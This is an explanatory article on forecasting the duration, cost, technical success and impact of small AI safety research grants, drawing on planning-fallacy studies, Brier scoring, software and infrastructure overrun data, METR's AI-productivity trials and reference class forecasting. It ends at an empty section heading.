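# Forecasting the Success of Early-Stage AI Safety Research Projects

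## What has to be forecast when a project starts

AI safety research looks for ways to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act in ways nobody intended. Much of the work happens in small projects, where a few people pick a question, plan several months of work, and ask for money and computing power before they have a main result. Anyone making decisions about such an early-stage project, including the researchers, has to forecast how long it will take, how much computing power it will use, whether the experiment will work, and whether anyone will use the results.

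Some of these projects are very small. *Red Team*, a March 2026 call for proposals from Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs, invited teams to build datasets of lies by language models. Each accepted team gets a $10,000 stipend and up to $2,000 in compute, and must submit its work about eleven weeks after the proposal deadline. Other teams then build detectors and try to catch the lies.

The Alignment Project, an international fund launched in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supports larger projects. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* includes among its examples work by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are testing a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model during training) whose behaviour should be easier to predict than that of existing ones. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris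 of MIT are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget. Seed grants from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, fall in between, at $20,000 to $200,000 over six to twelve months according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).

In an invented project of about that size, two researchers want to build a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and use it to flag answers that the model internally represents as false. They plan to take 26 weeks and spend $150,000, including $10,000 for 4,000 GPU-hours at $2.50 each. A GPU-hour is one hour on one of the processors that run most AI models. Their plan has five steps.

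| Step of the invented project | Weeks | Chance of success, if the earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Build a dataset of true and false answers | 4 | 90% |
| Get a probe to work on a small model | 3 | 80% |
| Transfer the probe to a large model | 6 | 50% |
| Compare it with baselines (simpler methods for the same job) | 5 | 70% |
| Write up | 8 | – |

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of getting the full result is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 0.25. By the two researchers' own estimates, they will get the full result about one time in four, even though no single step has less than a 50% chance. The write-up has no percentage because the researchers can write up a failure too.

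### Time, compute, result, impact

The invented plan covers time (26 weeks), compute (4,000 GPU-hours) and the technical result (the chances in the table). It does not yet cover impact, meaning whether anyone outside the team will use the probe and what difference that will make.

Compute needs its own forecast partly because funders often provide it separately from cash. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on models whose weights anyone can download. A team can't use leftover credits to pay a researcher, and if it runs out of credits in week 12, it may have to stop even if it is on schedule.

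Impact is the hardest of the four to forecast, but funders still ask about it. The UK AI Security Institute wants "clear pathways to impact" from projects in its Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project, according to its *Grants* page. It also wants research that would not happen without the money, and judging that requires forecasting what would happen without the grant.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the next. The two invented researchers could finish by the end of week 26, within budget, and find that the probe does not transfer, or that it transfers but loses to a baseline. The same could happen in real work of this kind. The central question of the lie-detection competition is how much more testers can learn with access to a model's internals than from outside. Similarly, even if Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser proves as predictable at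 scale as they hope, they will still have to find out whether that predictability gives practical control over what a model learns. And a probe that beats every baseline has no impact if the companies that run large models never use it.

A project can still be useful if its technical result is bad. A clear failure to transfer, published promptly, might save several other teams six weeks each. Some of the forecasts also depend on one another. If the transfer step needs a second attempt, for example, the project takes more weeks and more GPU-hours.

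### Who makes the forecasts

The applicant makes the first forecast, usually in very little space. For the Alignment Project's first round, which opened in July 2025, the initial form allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timeline, and 200 on the budget, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Reviewers judged whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver.

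The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so fewer than one applicant in thirteen got a grant. It rejected about seven in eight applicants on the basis of the short form, then funded more than half of the shortlist. The institute had planned to finish the first stage within a week of the deadline. If applicants used the full word limits, 800 forms would contain about 960,000 words in those three fields alone. At that speed, a reviewer can see whether a timeline looks sensible but can hardly test it.

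The total is a little unclear. The announcement gives £27 million as the funding available, while the programme's site, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, lists over £27 million for over 60 projects in the first round. If £27 million went to 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, within the fund's range of £50,000 to £1 million. Small grants are no easier to get. A new initiative, grantmaking.ai, funded 33 projects from 581 applications in a $1 million round, according to Manifund.

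With odds like these, confident proposals seem to do better, at least in medicine. In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2024) counted words such as "unique" and "revolutionary" in more than 11,000 funded and rejected biomedical proposals. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder, the estimated chance of funding rose from 14% for the least promotional proposals to 22% for the most promotional. The association held when they controlled for the applicant's past record, but the wording may not explain all of it. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) found that proposals with more of these words also combined earlier work in more unusual ways. Neither team examined whether the more promotional proposals had worse timelines. Still, an applicant who knows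 these results has little reason to state a 50% chance of success for the riskiest step.

Optimism in a proposal may be sincere, as in the planning fallacy, where people underestimate the time and cost of their own project even when they know that similar projects overran. It may also be strategic misrepresentation, where applicants deliberately shade costs and benefits to win approval. A reviewer cannot tell which from the estimate alone. Payment terms can give teams a small incentive to be realistic. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears against reports on milestones, so a team that promises a dataset in week 4 and finishes it in week 9 may be paid late.

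Funders should want accurate forecasts, since a bad one spends money that a better project could have used, but wanting accuracy may not be enough. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, observes that in many fields the rewards for seeming confident or loyal to a group overwhelm the rewards for being right. Muehlhauser was writing for the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which had just started attaching probabilities to its own grants. Funders also misjudge their own plans. When the UK institute announced its 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open in the summer, but it later wrote that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely.

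Finally, the research lead makes a forecast each time the team decides whether to continue. No reviewer checks that forecast, and the lead has reasons to want to continue, such as keeping colleagues employed and avoiding what would seem like a waste of months of work.

### The inside view and the outside view

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he put together in the 1970s to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the team had an outline and a couple of chapters, and he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten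 years, though his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's.

The two-year estimates came from the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the project itself, such as how many chapters remained and how long each would take. Fox's second answer came from the outside view, a forecast based on the outcomes of similar past projects. Those projects form the reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is the base rate, here 40% for never finishing. A forecaster starts with the base rate and can then adjust it using knowledge of the particular case. Fox rated the team slightly below average, so the team should have forecast a slightly worse result than similar teams had achieved.

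Kahneman explains the miss by saying that nobody can list in advance all the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles that will delay a project. Each is unlikely, but some will happen in a long project, and the record of past projects already includes such delays. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute the error to people's habit of treating each problem as unique and so ignoring the statistics of the past.

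The team ignored them too. It finished the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest, and the book was never used. Even an accurate forecast of the completion date would therefore have missed the project's lack of impact. Kahneman calls the closeness of Fox's range a fluke and does not count it as evidence for the outside view. The argument for the outside view is only that a well-chosen reference class makes the forecast roughly right.

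An AI safety team will often have no Seymour Fox to ask, and people are tempted to use looser comparisons instead. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, recommends dropping the term "outside view" because people now use it for much more than counting how often similar things happened. One loose comparison is between the invented project's plan, which allows four weeks for a dataset, and the lie-detection competition, which allows about eleven. The difference is a reason to recheck the four weeks, but it isn't a base rate, because a deadline shows how long an organiser allowed, not how long the teams needed.

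### Calibration and the Brier score

If the invented probe fails to transfer, that one outcome can't show whether the researchers were wrong to give that step a 50% chance. Over many forecasts, though, an observer can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a research lead is well calibrated, about 70% of the steps she rates at 70% succeed. Most people start out overconfident. According to typical figures that Muehlhauser gives from the research, statements that people make with 90% confidence might be true 70% of the time, and those they make with 75% confidence, 60% of the time. A few hours of practice on quiz questions improves calibration a good deal, but the improvement may not carry over to forecasts about experiments.

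Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A funder whose grants succeed half the time can forecast 50% for every grant and be perfectly calibrated, but this doesn't help anyone choose between them. Forecasts also need resolution, the ability to distinguish events that happen from those that do not.

The Brier score rewards both. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

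$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *y* is the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a forecaster who is always completely certain and right to 1 for one who is always completely certain and wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

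Suppose the invented team builds its dataset (forecast 90%), gets the probe to work on the small model (80%) and fails at the transfer (50%). The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.25, so the score, which is their mean, is 0.10. If the researchers had put 95% on the transfer to please a funder, its squared difference would have been 0.90 and the score about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50% for all three.

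In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a score that forecasters could not improve by stating something other than what they believed. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Such a score is now called a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that the true probability gets the best score on average. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, calculates that a forecast 10 percentage points off the true probability adds only 0.01 to the expected score. Brier added up the errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every score, so older figures may run from 0 to 2.

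*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) expresses the score as calibration error minus resolution plus a term for how uncertain the events were to begin with. If a funder gives ten grants a 70% chance of success and ten others a 30% chance, and seven of the first group and three of the second succeed, the calibration error is zero. The resolution is 0.04 and the uncertainty is 0.25, so the score is 0.21. A colleague who gave all twenty a 50% chance would be just as well calibrated but would score 0.25.

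That uncertainty term depends on the projects, not on the forecaster's skill, so comparing raw scores can mislead. The term is largest when half the projects succeed. If one in ten succeeds, a funder can forecast 10% for every project, without distinguishing between them, and score 0.09. Hoessly therefore warns against comparing scores across different sets of cases and against treating a low score as proof of good calibration. A funder of near-certainties or very long shots will usually score better than an equally skilled funder of projects like the invented probe's transfer step, which has close to a 50% chance of success.

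## How far research and engineering estimates miss

Most of the evidence on project forecasts comes from researchers comparing a job's estimated time or cost with the actual figure. They have done this for student theses, software, dams and, more recently, programming with AI tools. The estimates are usually too low, but the size of the error varies a great deal, and researchers disagree about the cause.

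### Student theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were in the last semester of an honours thesis. Each student gave three dates for handing in the thesis: a best estimate, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as poorly as possible. The course coordinator then recorded when each thesis arrived.

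| What the students predicted | Average days from the phone call | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 64% longer than their best estimates. This understates the overrun, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later. The students were also close to the end of their projects, when the remaining work should be easier to judge than in week 1. If the invented probe project overran by the same proportion, it would take about 43 weeks instead of 26.

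A funder who distrusts a timeline may not get a more accurate one by asking for a worst-case date. Just over half of these students missed their worst-case dates. Those dates were off by 23.2 days on average, in one direction or the other, against 22.6 for the best estimates. Asking for pessimism pushed the dates later, which made them too late for some students and still too early for others. The best estimates had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did. A funder comparing timelines from two similar teams can therefore put some trust in which team is predicted to finish first, while doubting both dates.

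In a second study, with 104 students, Buehler and colleagues tested whether students predicted early finishes only to look good. They told some of the students in advance that the researchers would check their predictions, but this made no difference. School projects took 10.7 days on average, against a predicted 5.8. The students were 74% sure, on average, that they would finish these projects on time, and 37% of them did.

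In a third study, 78 students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how the work would go, 3% about what might go wrong and 7% about past projects. When students did recall a late project, they tended to blame something outside themselves that was unlikely to recur. Buehler and colleagues give the example of an academic who blames visiting in-laws for not finishing a weekend's work, and expects to finish everything this weekend because the in-laws are away. Such excuses help to explain the planning fallacy, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky named in 1979. *Backward planning*, a later paper on making such predictions more realistic, cites studies that found the fallacy in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

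Students' deadlines predicted when they would finish much better than their own estimates did. In the second study, 62 students had a deadline for their school project. On average, the deadline was 12.9 days away, and the students expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. About 81% met the deadline, but only 39% finished by the time they had predicted.

### Software and large projects

Software projects are closer to AI safety research in their tools and team sizes. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys first published between 1984 and 2002. They concluded that 60–80% of projects went over budget or schedule, and that the average overrun in effort and cost was probably 30–40%. One survey covered 72 American projects about the size of a small safety grant, averaging 10.5 months and $103,000 in early-1980s dollars. Of these,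 65% finished late and 4% early.

None of the ten surveys behind these figures used a random sample, and many relied on managers to report on their own projects, which gave the managers a reason to play down overruns.

A much larger and better-known figure comes from the Standish Group, a consultancy that reported an average cost overrun of 189% in its 1994 CHAOS report. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, give several reasons to doubt it. Standish sometimes describes the figure as 189% over the estimate and sometimes as 189% of the estimate, which would be an overrun of 89%. When Jørgensen and Moløkken recalculated the average from Standish's own breakdown, they got close to 89%. The figure also leaves out successful projects, and the questionnaire seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget. Standish gathered its data by asking executives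 to "share failure stories", and it refused to explain how it selected projects.

Jørgensen and Moløkken describe a project that cost about two and a half times its estimate but was excused in a report because its 146% overrun was below the inflated industry average. Anyone who applies an overrun figure to AI safety work should first check whether it includes projects that went well.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues) collects mean cost overruns for large projects: 40% for rail, 73% for IT, 96% for dams and 157% for the Olympic Games. Much of this research comes from Bent Flyvbjerg of Oxford and his co-authors. The IT figure is about double the average in the software surveys, and a few disastrous projects may account for part of the gap. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) argues that overruns have fat tails,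 meaning that extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve.

Fat tails make averages hard to use. If nine projects run 10% over budget and a tenth runs 640% over, the mean overrun is 73%, although no project's overrun was close to that. A small sample can also miss the disasters. If one project in ten is a disaster, a funder who looks at the records of five has a 59% chance of seeing none.

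### Programmers with AI tools

AI safety researchers now do much of their programming with AI, so their forecasts depend partly on how much time the tools save. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a randomised trial (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then, for nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use it.

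Developers in a METR study expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate than the developers', although METR offered to pay them for accuracy. Economists predicted a 39% reduction in time and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

These developers got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had just done the work, which is a reason to be wary of forecasts made from memory.

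People can also underestimate how much AI tools help. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in which developers finished a standard task 56% faster but estimated a gain of only about 35%. The paper attributes the difference to task complexity. That is plausible, since the Copilot task was to write a very basic web server, but the developers in METR's trial also knew their code unusually well, so AI could help them less.

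The 19% slowdown is now out of date, because it came from the tools of February to June 2025. METR (2026) began a second experiment that August, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4% faster, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers who didn't want to work without AI declined to take part, and 30–50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. The developers had some success predicting where AI would help most. According to *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), the speed-up was about 12% on tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the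 rest.

People's own reports give much higher numbers. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people take on work that AI makes easy, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR (2026) separately analyzed coding sessions by seven of its staff. It estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times on tasks done with AI, and treated those figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

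The newest experiment used a task much closer to AI research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. All participants used AI, so the pilot measured the gain from a better model, not the total gain from AI.

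METR also studied a whole company, Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

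AI very probably saves researchers time now, but none of these studies measured how much sooner a small research project finishes with it. If coding takes 10 of the 26 weeks in the invented plan and AI halves that time, the project takes 21 weeks. If the two researchers instead applied the survey's threefold speed-up to the whole plan, they would promise to finish in under nine weeks.

### Why the estimates are too low

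Buehler and colleagues attribute their results to optimism. They say people picture the plan going well and don't connect it with their past experience. Strategic misrepresentation is another possible cause, at least where a low estimate helps win funding. But estimates can also be too low without optimism or misrepresentation.

Picking the project with the shortest estimate can lead to an overrun even when estimates are right on average. Suppose five teams apply to do a project that would take any of them 40 weeks. Their honest estimates are 28, 34, 40, 46 and 52 weeks, which average 40. A funder who picks the shortest plan gets the 28-week team, which then overruns by 12 weeks, or 43%. This is the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the prize was worth. The more teams apply, the further below 40 weeks the lowest estimate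 is likely to be.

AI safety funders don't simply choose the shortest timeline, and a good reviewer might reject 28 weeks as unrealistic. But when many applicants compete for few grants, as in the Alignment Project's first round, those who overestimate what they will find can also have an advantage. A little evidence comes from software, where a Canadian survey in Moløkken and Jørgensen's review linked "price-to-win" estimates, which firms set to win the contract, with lower accuracy. Few respondents used them, though, and deliberate understatement would produce the same pattern.

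Researchers can also underestimate a project's length through plain error, by adding up the most likely time for each step and expecting the project to take that total. Suppose each of the five steps in the invented project has a 70% chance of taking the planned time and a 30% chance of taking twice as long. Each planned time is then an honest estimate of the most likely duration. If the delays are independent, the chance that all five steps finish on time is about 17% (0.7 to the fifth power), and the average total is about 34 weeks instead of 26. The project is therefore late 83% of the time and takes 30% longer than planned on average, much like the projects in the software surveys.

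Because such different causes can produce similar overruns, telling them apart takes other kinds of evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Optimism | People underestimate even when a low figure gains them nothing, and outsiders do not |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Teams privately expect to take longer than they tell the funder |
| Winner's curse | Overruns grow with the number of applicants per grant, while the applicants' estimates are right on average |
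| Complexity or plain error | Insiders and outsiders miss in the same way, and better information shrinks the misses |

The student studies favour optimism as the explanation for missed estimates. The students had no grant to win, and nobody selected them for their short timelines. In a fifth study, observers who predicted when a student would finish overestimated the time. If hidden complexity had caused the students to underestimate, the observers should have underestimated too. However, outsiders aren't always more cautious, since the experts in METR's first trial expected larger time savings from AI than the developers did.

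Researchers disagree about why large construction projects overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the root cause is bias, which includes both sincere optimism and deliberate understatement. The errors have persisted for decades and are mostly optimistic, which supports their view. They wrote their 2018 paper in reply to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who had called their findings "myths".

Love and his co-authors think that complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting explain overruns better than optimism or dishonesty does. Cantarelli and colleagues summarise three arguments for this view: estimators are sometimes too pessimistic, large projects have many estimators whose individual biases may partly cancel out, and researchers who assume bias may be biased themselves. Poor estimates don't show whether planners were optimistic, dishonest or short of information, even if, as a defender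 of Flyvbjerg could argue, planners know large projects are complex and should allow for it.

The two sides also disagree about how to measure overruns. Flyvbjerg's team compares the final cost with the budget at the time of the decision to build. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the later budget in the contract, which usually makes the overrun smaller. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answer that the contract budget is right for judging contractors, but they want to know whether decision makers had good information when they approved the project. A grantmaker is in the same position as those decision makers, so the estimate in the application is the one to compare with the outcome.

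Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also object that the original sample of 258 transport projects was unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agree, and say they pointed this out in 2002. They argue that the sample understates overruns, because badly run projects are less likely to keep good data or release it. That seems likely, but it is a guess about projects that nobody measured.

Cantarelli and colleagues call the science "far from settled". Their paper has links to both camps, because Cantarelli co-signed Flyvbjerg's reply and co-author Jeffrey Pinto has written with Love. In a 2022 article, Pinto, Love and Lavagnon Ika argued that bias and error together explain overruns better than either does alone.

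A funder's remedy depends on why an estimate is wrong. A pilot experiment can reduce plain error but won't stop an applicant from deliberately skewing the figures. The funder has to correct for the winner's curse by discounting the winning estimate, since the applicant may have done nothing wrong. Comparing a plan with the record of similar funded projects, which the next section covers, can correct for all three problems without separating them.

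### What carries over to small research projects

The thesis study is probably the best guide to a small AI safety project, because a thesis is also research that takes months, with one person doing most of the work. AI safety researchers will probably err in the same direction and also be overconfident, but a sample of 37 psychology students at one university is too narrow to show how large the error would be for a team that trains probes.

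The software average of 30–40% is a reasonable second guide, but a software firm usually knows that it can build the product given enough time, whereas the invented probe may never transfer to the large model. If it didn't, the researchers would skip the five weeks of comparison with baselines, write up the negative result and finish early, in week 21, so the failed project would count as a success in overrun statistics.

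The cost figures for dams and the Olympics are a poor guide to grant-funded research. A government that has built half a dam will often find more money, but a team with a $150,000 grant usually can't spend more than that. When the work is harder than expected, the team has to ask for an extension, work unpaid or do less.

Doing less than planned is the hardest of these to see in the data. The students with deadlines mostly met them, however far off their own predictions were, and researchers with a grant end date can meet it by reducing the project's scope. Suppose two teams carry out the invented plan. One drops the large model, writes up the small-model result and stops in week 26. The other completes the whole plan and takes 36 weeks. The first team has no recorded overrun and the second has one of 38%, although the second did far more of what the funder paid for.

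In other fields too, the finished work can differ from the plan, which makes it hard to measure how far an estimate missed. Buehler and colleagues cite the Sydney Opera House, which planners expected to open in 1963 for $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 for $102 million, so even a cost of more than 14 times the estimate understates the miss. In software, Moløkken and Jørgensen found the delivered features hard to measure. Managers in one survey said that 72% of users were satisfied, while Standish claimed that only 7.3% of projects delivered everything in the original specification. Some developers in METR's second experiment said that the quality of their work, such as how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, which makes completion times with and without AI harder to compare.

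A record of how many weeks a project took is therefore useful only alongside a record of what the team delivered. For the invented project, the team would have to name the large model and list the baselines in its proposal before work starts. If the team promises only "an evaluation of the probe", almost any result by week 26 will count as finishing on time.

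## Correcting an estimate with the record of similar projects

To correct a plan for overruns, a team can find out how much longer similar projects took than planned, then stretch its own plan to match. Researchers call this reference class forecasting. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed an early version in *Intuitive Prediction*. They called it a suggestion for better practice because nobody had evaluated it systematically. Flyvbjerg later adapted it for transport projects, and in the early 2000s the British government began to require it for large ones.

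### From ten past projects to an uplift

The forecaster first chooses a reference class, then divides each past project's actual length by its planned length. A project that was planned for 20 weeks but took 30 has a ratio of 1.5. Kahneman and Tversky recommend using overruns because they make unlike projects easier to compare. The percentage by which each project went over shows how realistic its planners were, even though projects in different technologies may have nothing in common in their costs.

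The third step is to sort the ratios and decide how likely the new project should be to finish on time. For an even chance, the forecaster uses the middle ratio. For an eight-in-ten chance, the forecaster uses the ratio that eight in ten past projects stayed within. The last step is to multiply the plan's original estimate by that ratio. The percentage this adds is the uplift.

Suppose the two invented researchers find ten past projects, also invented, with ratios of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.9, 2.4 and 3.5. Only two of the ten finished within their planned time. The table applies these ratios to the 26-week plan, assuming all of the $150,000 budget except the $10,000 for compute grows with the length of the project.

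| Basis of the corrected plan | Ratio | Uplift | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of past projects stayed within it (the median) | 1.4 | 40% | 36 weeks | $206,000 |
| Average of past projects (the mean) | 1.64 | 64% | 43 weeks | $240,000 |
| Eight in ten past projects stayed within it | 1.9 | 90% | 49 weeks | $276,000 |

The right row depends on what happens if the project runs over. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, recommends the median for investors with many projects, who can pay for one project's overrun with another's savings. For a single project that can't get more money, he recommends a figure that 80–90% of past projects stayed within. The two invented researchers are in that position, so they should plan for 49 weeks or promise less.

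For a funder with many grants, though, the median is too low if a few projects run far over. Ten teams funded for the median, about 36 weeks each, would have 364 weeks in total, but would need 426 if they repeated the record of the ten past projects. The funder should budget for the mean, about 43 weeks each. The gap between median and mean can be large in real data. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), a study for Britain's Department for Transport, includes 5,303 IT projects, whose median cost overrun was zero and whose mean was 42%.

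A record of only ten projects also makes the estimate slightly too optimistic. Eight of the ten stayed within 1.9 times their plans, but the chance that an eleventh will do so is about 73%, not 80%. If the new project is like the others, it is equally likely to take any of the eleven places when all are ranked by overrun, and only eight of those places are below 1.9.

Abandoned projects have no final length, but the researchers can still include them at the long end of the list, as projects that would have missed any deadline. Adding two of them to the ten raises the median length from 36 weeks to 40, and the length that covers eight in ten projects from 49 weeks to 91.

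The past plans also have to be the same kind as the new one. If the 26 weeks already include a few spare weeks for delays and the past plans did not, applying the uplift will count the delays twice. Similarly, ratios based on detailed plans made after a pilot will be too low for a plan made before one.

### How well the method has worked

The best-known evidence for the method comes from British transport. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) studied 39 large projects that the government approved after making the method compulsory in 2003. Their average cost overrun was 5%, compared with 38% before the requirement.

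The 38% comes from a different study, Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002), which covered 50 public projects, not only transport. Park could not assemble a matching group because the government had not kept the older records. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, which tend to overrun less than other transport projects. In Flyvbjerg's data, the average overrun was 20% for roads and 45% for rail.

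A larger budget also lowers the measured overrun without reducing what a project costs. Park measured overruns against budgets that included the allowance for risk, and the standard uplift for a road, at the median, was 15%. Suppose a road was originally estimated at £100 million and cost £120.4 million, which is Flyvbjerg's average overrun for roads. Against a budget of £115 million, the overrun is 4.7%, the same as Park's average for roads. The exact match is partly luck, but it shows that a different mix of projects and bigger budgets could explain the whole fall in overruns.

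That would still be a success, because the method is meant to make budgets realistic. The department aimed for half of its projects to stay within budget, and 62% did. Park also looked at 68 American projects whose planners used Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer simulates the plan many times with randomly drawn costs. Those planners aimed for 70% of projects to stay within budget, and 53% did. This is some evidence that the British result wasn't just due to better estimating everywhere, although the two countries may differ in other ways.

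The British overruns varied more than the American ones, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points compared with 27. An uplift raises every estimate in a class by the same proportion, so it can improve a funder's calibration but can't show which projects in the class will overrun. Park left out cancelled projects, which may have been among the worst.

*Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) used real project data to compare reference class forecasting with Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, which forecasts the rest of a project from the work done and money spent so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both time and cost. It is unclear how much data this result rests on. The paper used 56 construction projects according to the Department for Transport's study, but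 one according to Cantarelli and colleagues.

Batselier and Vanhoucke's forecast was fixed before the project started, but a team in week 12 will want to use what it has learned since. *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2017) therefore combines the record of similar projects with the project's own progress. The method gives recent progress more weight than older progress and can use similar past projects to decide how much more. The best version made time forecasts about 15% more accurate than a standard method that assumes the remaining work will go to plan. But that version used the weighting that turned out to be best, which a team can't know in advance.

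In their 2025 review of 61 articles, Cantarelli and colleagues found that most results favour the method, with some important exceptions. For 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the best forecasts before the design was finished, but simple regression (fitting a line to past data) did better afterwards. A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland found no urgent reason to adopt it, perhaps because the existing forecasts were fairly accurate. A study of a chemical company found it suited large groups of similar projects but not small, varied groups like those most AI safety funders have.

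A 2017 article in the review found no experimental and statistically validated research on whether the method works outside engineering. The case for using the method in AI safety therefore rests mostly on the general reasoning behind the outside view and on evidence from construction.

Many of the tests also applied the method to projects that were already finished, so they can't show how people behave when they know someone will adjust their estimates. Several studies in the review point out that applicants could respond by submitting lower estimates. If every applicant knows that a funder adds 40%, a team that expects to need 31 weeks can write 22. A funder can discourage this by keeping a record of each applicant's past estimates and results.

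A generous budget can also encourage spending. Flyvbjerg quotes a saying from the construction business that reserves get spent because they are there, and recommends combining uplifts with tight contracts and cost control. A grantmaker could approve 49 weeks of funding but release only 36 at first, and ask the team to explain why it needs the rest.

The main case study against reference class forecasting is *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019), which follows a programme to replace Denmark's railway signals. The programme's budget of 23.6 billion kroner was based on the method, but managers later announced that they would spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and scale back the project's ambitions. Themsen concludes that the method did not make the estimate more accurate. He argues that no technique can remove bias,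 because people with their own interests produce every estimate, including one that starts from past projects.

A single case can't show that much. If a budget is large enough for eight projects in ten, two in ten will still exceed it, and the signalling programme could have been one of them. But the case does show that a cost forecast doesn't cover delays or reduced scope. A programme could spend its full reserve, finish nine years late and deliver less than planned, and still come in on budget.

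### Rejecting good projects

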